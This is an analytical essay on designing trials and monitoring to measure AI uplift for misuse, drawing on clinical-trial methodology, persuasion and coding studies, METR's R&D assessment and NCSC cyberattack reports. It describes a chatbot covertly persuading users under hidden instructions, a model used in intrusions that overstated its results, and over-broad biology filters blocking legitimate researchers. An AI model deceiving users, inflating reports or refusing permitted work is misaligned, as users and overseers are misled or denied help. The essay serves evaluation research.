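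Dropout can make the measured effect of AI too large or too small. *Principles and Guidelines* gives an example in which the controls who find the tasks hardest leave, and says that this inflates the effect because the remaining controls are more skilled. If the analysis covers only the people who remain, however, this dropout would shrink the effect, because stronger controls narrow the gap between the groups. It would inflate the effect if researchers counted everyone who left as a failure and some of them would have succeeded had they stayed.

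Low power also exaggerates the effects that trials do detect. With five successes among the controls, Active Site's trial could have produced a significant result only if the observed ratio was at least 2.6. If the true ratio had been 1.5, every significant result would have overstated it by more than 70%. So a small trial can overstate uplift as well as give false reassurance by missing it. Developers should work out which errors a particular trial was most prone to, rather than adjust every estimate upwards.

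### Stricter tests or richer description

Experts on these trials disagree on how much weight significance tests should carry. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a *p*-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has caused something, because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. It also recommends planning sample sizes for the stricter threshold, but allows a looser one for direct replications and very large preregistered trials.

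A stricter significance threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. In a test for danger, it reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, a trial would need about 540 people per arm instead of 320. If Active Site's trial had used the stricter threshold with the same participants, its power to detect a doubling of the odds would have fallen from 36% to about 10%, and its power to detect a tripling from 73% to less than 40%. A false alarm might delay a release or lead to safeguards that annoy legitimate biologists. Those harms are real, but they are much easier to reverse than an outbreak.

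*Principles and Guidelines* warns against treating a large *p*-value as proof of no effect. When researchers expect little or no effect, it suggests equivalence testing, a close relative of non-inferiority testing. Developers could therefore keep the strict standard but apply it to the claim of safety. To claim that its model doesn't double novices' success, a company would then need about 780 people per arm instead of 460, assuming the model really had no effect.

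Romero-Severson and colleagues would largely give up on significance tests for uplift because, they argue, people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer an approach they call "description over power". Researchers would divide the task into segments, record the number and type of mistakes in each, and treat observations of how people use the model as a main result alongside the numbers. Everyone would attempt every segment, even after failing an earlier one, so researchers could see which segments AI helps with.

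In early sessions of their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found its interruptions distracting. The text-based o1 model seemed to stop inventing buttons, although users complained about its long answers. None of this would show up in a *p*-value, and it suggests that part of the barrier was a fault that developers could soon fix.

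The pilot illustrates the limits of descriptive results. On the first attempt, one of the five controls and three of the five people with AI completed every step, a ratio of 3. After two attempts, the totals were three and four, a ratio of 1.3. The researchers define success as detection of the protein by laboratory analysis, and by that measure the totals were two and three. A reader could quote the first or second result depending on whether they expected danger. Even if all five people with AI had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 45%.

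Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the sample size at 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that probability is 1%, the study would need about 100 people with AI. The reasoning seems to be that such an attacker would make about 100 attempts, so even a 1% chance of success matters. Unlike the usual calculation, this accounts for persistence. But if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and reaching 95% takes about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show that the model was responsible unless the control group was large enough for comparison.

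They justify their position partly by saying that regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from these studies. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs something close to one. Descriptive results can reveal a danger that a significance test would miss, such as when one participant finds an unexpected way to succeed, but they can't support a claim that a model is safe because they don't put an upper limit on the danger. That claim requires an interval that lies below a margin set in advance, from a trial known to be able to detect useful help.

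The two kinds of evidence are compatible, and the Active Site trial produced both. Rodriguez and colleagues found wrong advice in the trial's transcripts of a kind that newer models tend not to give. That would be a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to a model released in 2026, even if the interval had been narrow.

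## Evidence from ordinary use

Outside a controlled study, people with access to an AI model may ignore it, use it badly or never mention the subject it could help them with. Researchers have measured how much this matters in medicine, political persuasion and software development. The closest evidence on deliberate harm is mostly reports of past cyberattacks.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

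The clearest model of a pragmatic AI trial is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients who would see a doctor in a richer country. Fifty-two had an AI adviser in their electronic patient records, and the other 51 used the same records with the adviser switched off. Together, the two groups saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025.

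The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It analysed the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers didn't have to ask it anything, and they could ignore it. The organisers offered no reward for following it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a mistake such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had AI.

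Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). The raw figures slightly favour the control arm, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI. Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two arms' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Random assignment was by officer, not by patient, and 103 officers were too few for chance to balance the arms across 16 clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI arm's patients but only 8.6% of the control arm's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 1.9% of the AI arm's patients and 13% of the control arm's. If the AI arm had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its overall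 result would look worse even if the adviser helped. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

In this example of Simpson's paradox, AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI arm has a higher overall failure rate because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic with sicker patients.

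The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so one busy officer with an unusual number of failures has less influence on the result. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

The adjusted result is the better guide because it was the main analysis and the imbalance between clinics was large. It still calls for some caution, because the adjustment changes the direction of the effect and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

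The result was imprecise mainly because Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and few changes to a clinic's routine are that effective. They partly attribute the imprecision to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the control arm was 2%, as their sample-size calculation had assumed. Deaths and hospital stays matter more but were much rarer, affecting 17 patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI arm. Detecting a modest effect on those would have required more than 100,000 patients.

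### Good advice, partly followed

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the adviser's red alerts. It rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The British members of the public who used chatbots for medical scenarios also missed much of what the models could offer, but they had to describe the symptoms themselves and had no training. In Kenya the advice reached trained practitioners automatically, and much of it still went unused. The trial doesn't show why, but officers may have been short of time, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, or they may have disagreed with the advice. These figures cover only red alerts, which flagged problems the adviser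 classed as critical, so they don't describe its advice in general.

Better compliance might not have changed the main result much. Many of the patients had infections that would probably have cleared up within two weeks anyway, and advice can be safe and appropriate without affecting how a patient feels on day 14.

The adviser did improve the officers' notes. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they agreed with the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times higher in the AI arm. The treatment plans and the completeness of the notes improved by a similar amount. But officers could copy the adviser's text into the record, so a better note may not mean that the patient got better care. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic prescribing barely changed. If the notes had been the trial's main outcome, the adviser would have looked like a clear success whether or not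 patients got better care. Evaluators take the same risk when they grade written plans instead of laboratory work.

Some features of the trial probably made the adviser's effect look smaller. A configuration error briefly gave some control officers the adviser, affecting 45 consultations, and officers in the two arms worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. The clinics also had regular audits and feedback, which left less for the adviser to improve. The first two are flaws in the comparison, but the audits and feedback are part of the setting, and a pragmatic trial at worse-run clinics might well have found a larger benefit.

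### Open and covert persuasion

The gap between favourable conditions and ordinary use is much wider in research on political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people ranging from random members of the public to world-champion debaters. Participants rated a statement about British policy before and after discussing it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

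In another of their experiments, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

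Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomised them.

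For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

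| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for payments of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The covert effect on the three questions was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change in support for the payments was not distinguishable from zero.

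### Exposure and the effect of each exposure

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. An experiment that starts with a conversation measures only the second. The effect on a whole population depends on both:

average change = share of people exposed × average change among those exposed

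In the covert group, 40% of participants never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that could come up naturally in many conversations. When only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen.

Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those people. The same calculation estimates the benefit of good use in an uplift trial. The rarity of arguments therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five comes from what happened to people who did receive an argument.

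One plausible explanation is that a passing mention persuades people much less than a debate does. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. More frequent mentions don't seem to have made up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

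Timing also affects the comparison, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some participants had met the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among those with an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. That analysis was unplanned, and the people in it might differ from the rest, but the effect may well have faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

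Velez and colleagues cancelled their later survey because the covert effect was so small, which leaves it unclear how much of the 21-point change lasted. The 21-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the long-term difference between the two methods.

A strong effect can still matter less than a weak one if few people are exposed to it. If only 2% of a chatbot's users ever have the open conversation, average opinion moves by 0.42 points, less than the 1 point estimated for covert persuasion. The open method would need to reach nearly 5% of users to match it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly expect mass influence to depend more on exposure than on persuasiveness.

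A company can't easily solve this by having its chatbot raise the subject more often. Even when the chatbot's instructions were this restrained, people in the covert group were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The results don't carry over directly to weapons or hacking. The target of persuasion hasn't asked for it, but someone planning an attack will start the conversation himself to get help, so the effect once a conversation begins is more relevant to his case. Velez and colleagues also didn't observe quite ordinary use, since they paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

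### From timing programmers to examining a company

People also use models every day to work on AI itself, and randomised trials of this use became harder to run as the models improved. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

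That trial is out of date as a measure of how current tools affect programmers' speed. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed programmers up. It could no longer rely on the same design, however, because programmers had become selective about taking part and some were running several AI agents at once.

Selective participation can hide a benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If programmers won't risk having to do the first kind without AI, and so enter only the second kind, the trial will show no effect. Running agents in parallel also makes the time spent on each task hard to define, for example when a programmer starts four agents and answers her email while they work. Any trial with a control arm needs people who will go without the model, and those people become fewer and less typical as the model becomes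 more useful.

Asking employees how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust their answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the broad questions and their framing, and people's poor record at this kind of estimate.

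METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies instead on the company's internal data. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. On their main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

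Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

This before-and-after comparison has no true control arm, only the company's own earlier trend, so anything else that changed around October 2025 could explain part of the difference. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the added 0.9, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.7. The 80% estimate is a judgment and has not been tested by experiment.

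Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, and models may have improved less at work with vague goals. Two weeks later, writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

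Still, unlike the 2025 trial, the assessment covers thousands of ordinary working decisions by skilled people who had months to learn the tools, and its outcome, better models, is the one that matters. The trial gave much stronger evidence about the effect of AI on a single task, but it couldn't show whether faster tasks led to faster research. A researcher who spends half her time coding and learns to code eight times as fast gets only about 1.8 times as much work done, because the other half takes as long as before.

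Evidence of this kind can affect a company's safety decisions. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI is met if overall progress is running, or is likely to run, at twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the redacted material. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

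METR's findings also raised doubts about an earlier decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Reports of AI-assisted attacks

Evidence about deliberate harm in ordinary use is much less systematic. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes reports from organisations in several sectors of attacks using software that lets AI agents carry out the steps. The software was made for security teams to test their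 own defences, but attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

The NCSC said that attackers had become faster and more persistent, at lower cost, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This fits the agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their aims.

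Three weeks earlier, at the launch of that review, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. If the increase began in September, the agency did not report it until late November. The delay is understandable, because victims need time to discover an intrusion and investigators need time to work out what tools the attacker used, but it makes incident reports a slow form of warning.

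AI developers' reports of misuse provide another kind of evidence. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. It also found that the model's output had sometimes overstated what the attacks had achieved, for instance by listing passwords that didn't work.

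Reports like this are valuable because the developer can read the conversations and see what the operator asked for, where the model failed and when a person had to step in. A victim usually sees only the result. But developers can describe only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. They also have no record of what people do with an open model on their own computers. If attackers are moving to such models, as the NCSC's account suggests, a company could report less misuse while total misuse rises.

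### Monitoring without a control group

After regulators approve a medicine, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, which can reveal harms too rare to appear in a trial. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most current AI testing to a clinical trial and argue that AI needs similar monitoring of what happens as people use systems in everyday settings.

Reports of side effects have two well-known weaknesses. There is no control group to show how many of the patients would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. With a drug, regulators at least have sales figures from which to estimate how many people took it. For AI-assisted attacks, there is no reliable count of how many people tried. The number of successful attacks that appear in the records depends on at least three quantities:

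recorded attacks = attempts × success rate × share that victims notice and trace to AI

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a month, 2% succeed, and investigators trace half of the successes to AI. That produces 100 recorded attacks. If the next month's total is 200, attackers may have made twice as many attempts, or their success rate may have doubled. The attacks may also be unchanged, with investigators now recognising AI in every case. Only a higher success rate would be uplift as a trial measures it, although twice as many attempts would do just as much damage.

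Monitoring works best when the harm is distinctive. Doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects in the early 1960s partly because the limb defects it caused were otherwise very rare. An attack that no human team could have carried out would be similarly easy to attribute to AI. The attacks in the NCSC's report exploit old weaknesses with known techniques, so it's much harder to tell how many would have happened without AI.

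The agency's statement is still reasonably strong evidence that attackers now use AI agents in real attacks. It comes from people who investigate incidents, and because there are reports from several sectors, a single unusual case is unlikely to explain it. It's weaker evidence about the size of the increase, because the NCSC gives no rate and no comparison with attacks that didn't use AI.

### Whether the rise contradicts the cyber trial

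The RAND trial found no significant uplift for completing a whole attack, but within a year of its last session the NCSC reported a marked rise. The two findings are compatible because the trial's result was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and because they describe different things.

The trial measured how far people got against a fixed set of practice systems. A criminal can choose among thousands of targets and needs only some of them to be badly defended. If he breaks into 1% of the organisations he attacks and can attack ten a week, he succeeds about once every ten weeks. If an agent lets him attack 100 a week at the same success rate, he succeeds about once a week. The trial couldn't have detected that kind of help, because participants could attack no more systems than the organisers supplied. The NCSC's emphasis on speed, cost and persistence suggests that much of the rise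 may be of this kind.

The technology had also changed. The trial's participants used chatbots from 2025, while the attackers in the NCSC's report used agents. A newer agent later solved all of the trial's challenges. Because the challenges stayed the same, this result is the best evidence that newer tools matter.

The operators also differ. Incident reports disproportionately cover attackers who had some success, while the trial's average included everyone who failed, many of them novices.

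Newer tools probably explain most of the timing. Criminals with motives and experience existed long before September 2026, whereas capable agents and cheap models to run them were recent. But the attack software also became widely available, which could have increased the number of attempts even if the models had stayed the same. To separate these causes, investigators would need to record which model and software each attacker used, how many targets he tried, and whether he had carried out similar attacks before. Developers could supply some of this information for models on their own servers, but for open models, most of it would have to come from computers that police seize.

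## Which kind of trial a dangerous-capability evaluation should copy

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before that harm occurs. The developer could copy an efficacy trial and test how much well-equipped operators can do with the model, or copy a pragmatic trial and test what ordinary people do with it. It could also run both kinds of test in sequence and keep monitoring after release.

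### The case for testing near the ceiling

The argument for copying an efficacy trial has three premises:

1. A release can be hard to reverse.
2. Attackers choose the best methods available to them.
3. Missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm.

Evaluators should therefore test a model close to the most it can do, with its safeguards off, good tools and capable operators.

Premise 1 is plainly true of open-weight models, but many leading models stay on the developer's servers, where the company can change the safeguards at any time. For example, *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Anthropic strengthened the model's cybersecurity filter after launch. However, a company can't take back what users have already learned or made, and it has to notice misuse before it can respond, so how far it can reverse a release depends on how quickly it detects misuse.

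Premise 2 applies even if most attackers have no team of engineers and use whatever is at hand, because better methods spread. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw when researchers first tested it. With better agent software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Once somebody publishes software like that, an attacker with little engineering skill can use it. For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of the model, so the premise doesn't require an unlimited ceiling.

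Premise 3 faces the most serious objection. Models do much better on written tasks than their users do in a laboratory, so tests near the ceiling will produce many false alarms, which also do harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the filter and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. After narrowing the filter in August, the company conceded that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use the model for their research.

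The usual reply compares the two costs. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one, then restriction is the better choice when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a needless restriction costs $100 million and a missed danger costs $9.9 billion, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

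This is a good reason to act cautiously on weak evidence, but it doesn't show that a ceiling test provides much evidence. Suppose a test raises the alarm for 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, and a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An alarm raises that chance only to 10.5%, while a pass lowers it to 5.3%, so this test is more useful when the model passes. As models improve, fewer of them pass, and developers need another way to tell which alarms matter.

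### What a pass can establish

Kent and Kitsios (2009) explain in *Against pragmatism* that an effective treatment can fail a pragmatic trial, because in ordinary clinics patients may skip doses, doctors may make poor diagnoses or staff may lack experience with it. If the treatment also fails an efficacy trial, which tests it under the most favourable conditions, it probably has no value. By the same reasoning, a model that gives no dangerous help to the best-equipped operators should be safe to release.

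Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the reasoning doesn't carry over. A model that completes a task can do it, so success sets a lower bound on the model's ability. Failure doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluators found the best prompts, tools and training. Doctors, by contrast, usually know roughly what conditions would favour a drug.

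In principle, evaluators' failure to draw out a dangerous ability is a reason to expect attackers to fail too, but only if the evaluators are better at it. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and permission to train it further. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Ceiling tests are therefore least conclusive for open-weight releases, which are also the hardest to reverse.

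Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss important abilities or methods of attack. That seems right for models close to a threshold, but it is less convincing for a model that fails even much easier tasks, since better tools would have to improve its performance a great deal to reach the threshold.

### The case for testing typical users

The argument for copying a pragmatic trial is that a government or company making a decision about a release wants to know what will happen afterward, not what could happen under ideal conditions. The outcome depends on the skill, patience and equipment that people actually have, so the best forecast comes from testing typical users in typical settings. The forecast must also still apply when somebody acts on it.

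Treweek and Zwarenstein give an example of narrow trial design helping to hide a danger. The VIGOR trial compared the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen. It excluded people who had recently had cardiovascular problems and followed the rest for an average of eight months. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events, but the explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart. The risk became undeniable only when a later trial followed patients for longer and admitted people at higher risk. Treweek and Zwarenstein believe that a more pragmatic trial would have spared many people from exposure to the drug. The manufacturer, Merck, also obscured worrying data for five years, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

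A pragmatic trial copies usual practice, which is feasible for hacking but not for biological weapons. Researchers planning a trial of back pain treatments can visit clinics to see what doctors do. Criminals break into computers every day, so investigators know a good deal about their tools and targets, and a hacking trial could imitate those. But biological attacks are extremely rare, the people who plan them hide what they are doing, and a typical chatbot user never tries anything of the kind. The designers of a biological weapons trial therefore have to invent the scenario, and the measured effect will depend heavily on what they invent.

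Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose no novice could succeed without a model, and the model gives ten in every 1,000 a 50% chance of success but doesn't help the rest. The average uplift is then half a percentage point, and a trial with 100 novices in the AI arm would have a 61% chance of recording no successes in that arm.

Kent and Kitsios broaden this objection, warning that an average can mislead even about the typical patient in a trial. In an invented example, a quarter of patients have a 20% risk of dying and the rest have a 1% risk. A drug cuts each patient's risk by a quarter, but its side effects kill another 1% of those who take it. The high-risk patients' death rate falls from 20% to 16%, while everyone else's rises from 1% to 1.75%. The overall rate falls from 5.75% to about 5.3%. A broad trial would correctly show that the drug saves lives on average,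 even though it raises the risk of death for three quarters of the people who take it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for people with different levels of risk or skill. But a trial needs many participants for those separate results to be reliable, and recruiting extra people from the group of most concern makes the trial less like ordinary use.

### Why a broad trial can be hard to apply

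Kent and Kitsios doubt that realistic results are easier to apply elsewhere, which supporters of pragmatic trials often assume. They compare a treatment's effect to the weight of a litre of water, which is a kilogram on Earth and a little over a third of that on Mars, with neither being the "true" weight. A treatment's effect likewise depends on the patients and circumstances, and a broad trial measures it for one particular mixture of them.

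Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to a novice's chance of success and 20 points to a trained scientist's. A trial with nine novices for every scientist would measure an average uplift of 2.9 points. If half of real attackers are trained scientists and the rest are novices, the average uplift among attackers is 10.5 points. The trial would therefore understate the uplift to attackers by a factor of more than three, even if its participants represented the general public.

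Treweek and Zwarenstein reply that doctors know much less about which patients will respond to a treatment than about which will get ill, so the average effect in an unselected group is usually the best guess for any individual. This is persuasive for a new patient who resembles the people in the trial, but weaker for misuse, because attackers are not a random sample of users and there are already good reasons to think that skill changes the effect.

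Kent and Kitsios also worry that testing a demanding treatment in a poorly equipped clinic makes today's usual care the standard, even though better care may be possible. Similarly, evaluators running an uplift trial can treat participants' clumsy use of a new model as a forecast of how attackers will use it a year later.

When an efficacy trial succeeds and a pragmatic trial fails, they advise concluding that the treatment works in some situations and not others. The same reasoning applies to a model that does very well on expert questions but gives novices no measurable help in the laboratory. The model's result is still valid, but it remains unclear which operators could use the ability.

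Finally, results from pragmatic trials go out of date quickly. The RAND cyberattack trial tested chatbots, and within months an agent could solve every challenge in it. Findings about people, such as how often they leave out important details or reject good advice, probably last longer than findings about a particular model. But findings about people also become less relevant once an agent does most of the steps itself.

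### Running the tests in stages

Treweek and Zwarenstein think most treatments with a well-understood mechanism should have a small efficacy trial first. If the treatment fails that trial, nobody needs to run another. If it works, a pragmatic trial should follow. The same approach applied to AI has three stages.

| Stage | What would start it | What the result could change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
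| Ceiling tests | A new model, better tools or a much larger computing budget | Which dangers need strong safeguards | Days to weeks |
| Controlled trials with people | A ceiling test that can't rule out a danger, or a clear jump since the last model tested with people | Whether to tighten or relax those safeguards | Months |
| Monitoring | The first users outside the company | Whether to restrict or withdraw the model | As long as people use it |

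The plan assumes that a model which passes the ceiling tests needs no trial with people. Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds counts against this assumption, and they add that warning signs may not appear before the dangerous ability does. Developers can reduce both problems by leaving a wide margin and testing often. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with part of the AI Act, calls for repeated testing. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, companies run lighter tests whenever a model reaches set trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users or new tools.

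The plan also assumes that a trial with people can show which alarms from the ceiling tests matter. A trial small enough to be practical often can't show that uplift is small. It can still be useful for detecting a large effect or finding where users get stuck, provided the developer keeps its strong safeguards in place in the meantime. If the developer relaxes them because a small trial found no significant effect, adding the trial makes the decision worse.

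Monitoring is the last safeguard in this plan, but it detects harm only after someone has attempted it, and one biological attack could be catastrophic. A company can reduce that risk by limiting early access, unless the model is open-weight. The Code's examples of safety measures include gradual access, in which a company starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in.

Treweek and Zwarenstein also recommend the opposite order when nobody understands how a treatment works, with a pragmatic trial first and then a narrower one in any group with strikingly different results. This advice arguably applies to AI models. But giving a possibly dangerous model to a broad sample of the public to find out who can misuse it would be reckless, though an early trial with harmless tasks would not be.

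### Whether a stage can finish in time

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so ceiling tests can usually finish before a release. But even these tests can run short of time. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. The company extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushing its teams.

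Trials with people take much longer. If recruitment takes four weeks, laboratory work eight and analysis four, a trial lasts 16 weeks even when the laboratory is ready at the start. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model, with safeguards, less than three months after giving a few organisations access to such a model. At that pace, a trial that starts when one model is released will end after the next has appeared.

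Researchers therefore can't use a trial with people to decide each release separately, but they could use one to assess a level of ability. They would keep a laboratory and a control arm running, admit new participants every few weeks and give them the latest model. The results would come too late for some models but would inform the safeguards for all models of similar ability. Under the Code, a company can already rely partly on an earlier assessment if a new model scores no higher than an accepted one on relevant tests and has no other worrying differences. That rule saves work on smaller models but doesn't cover a new model that is more capable than any before it, which is when a trial would be most useful.

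### Four decisions that need different evidence

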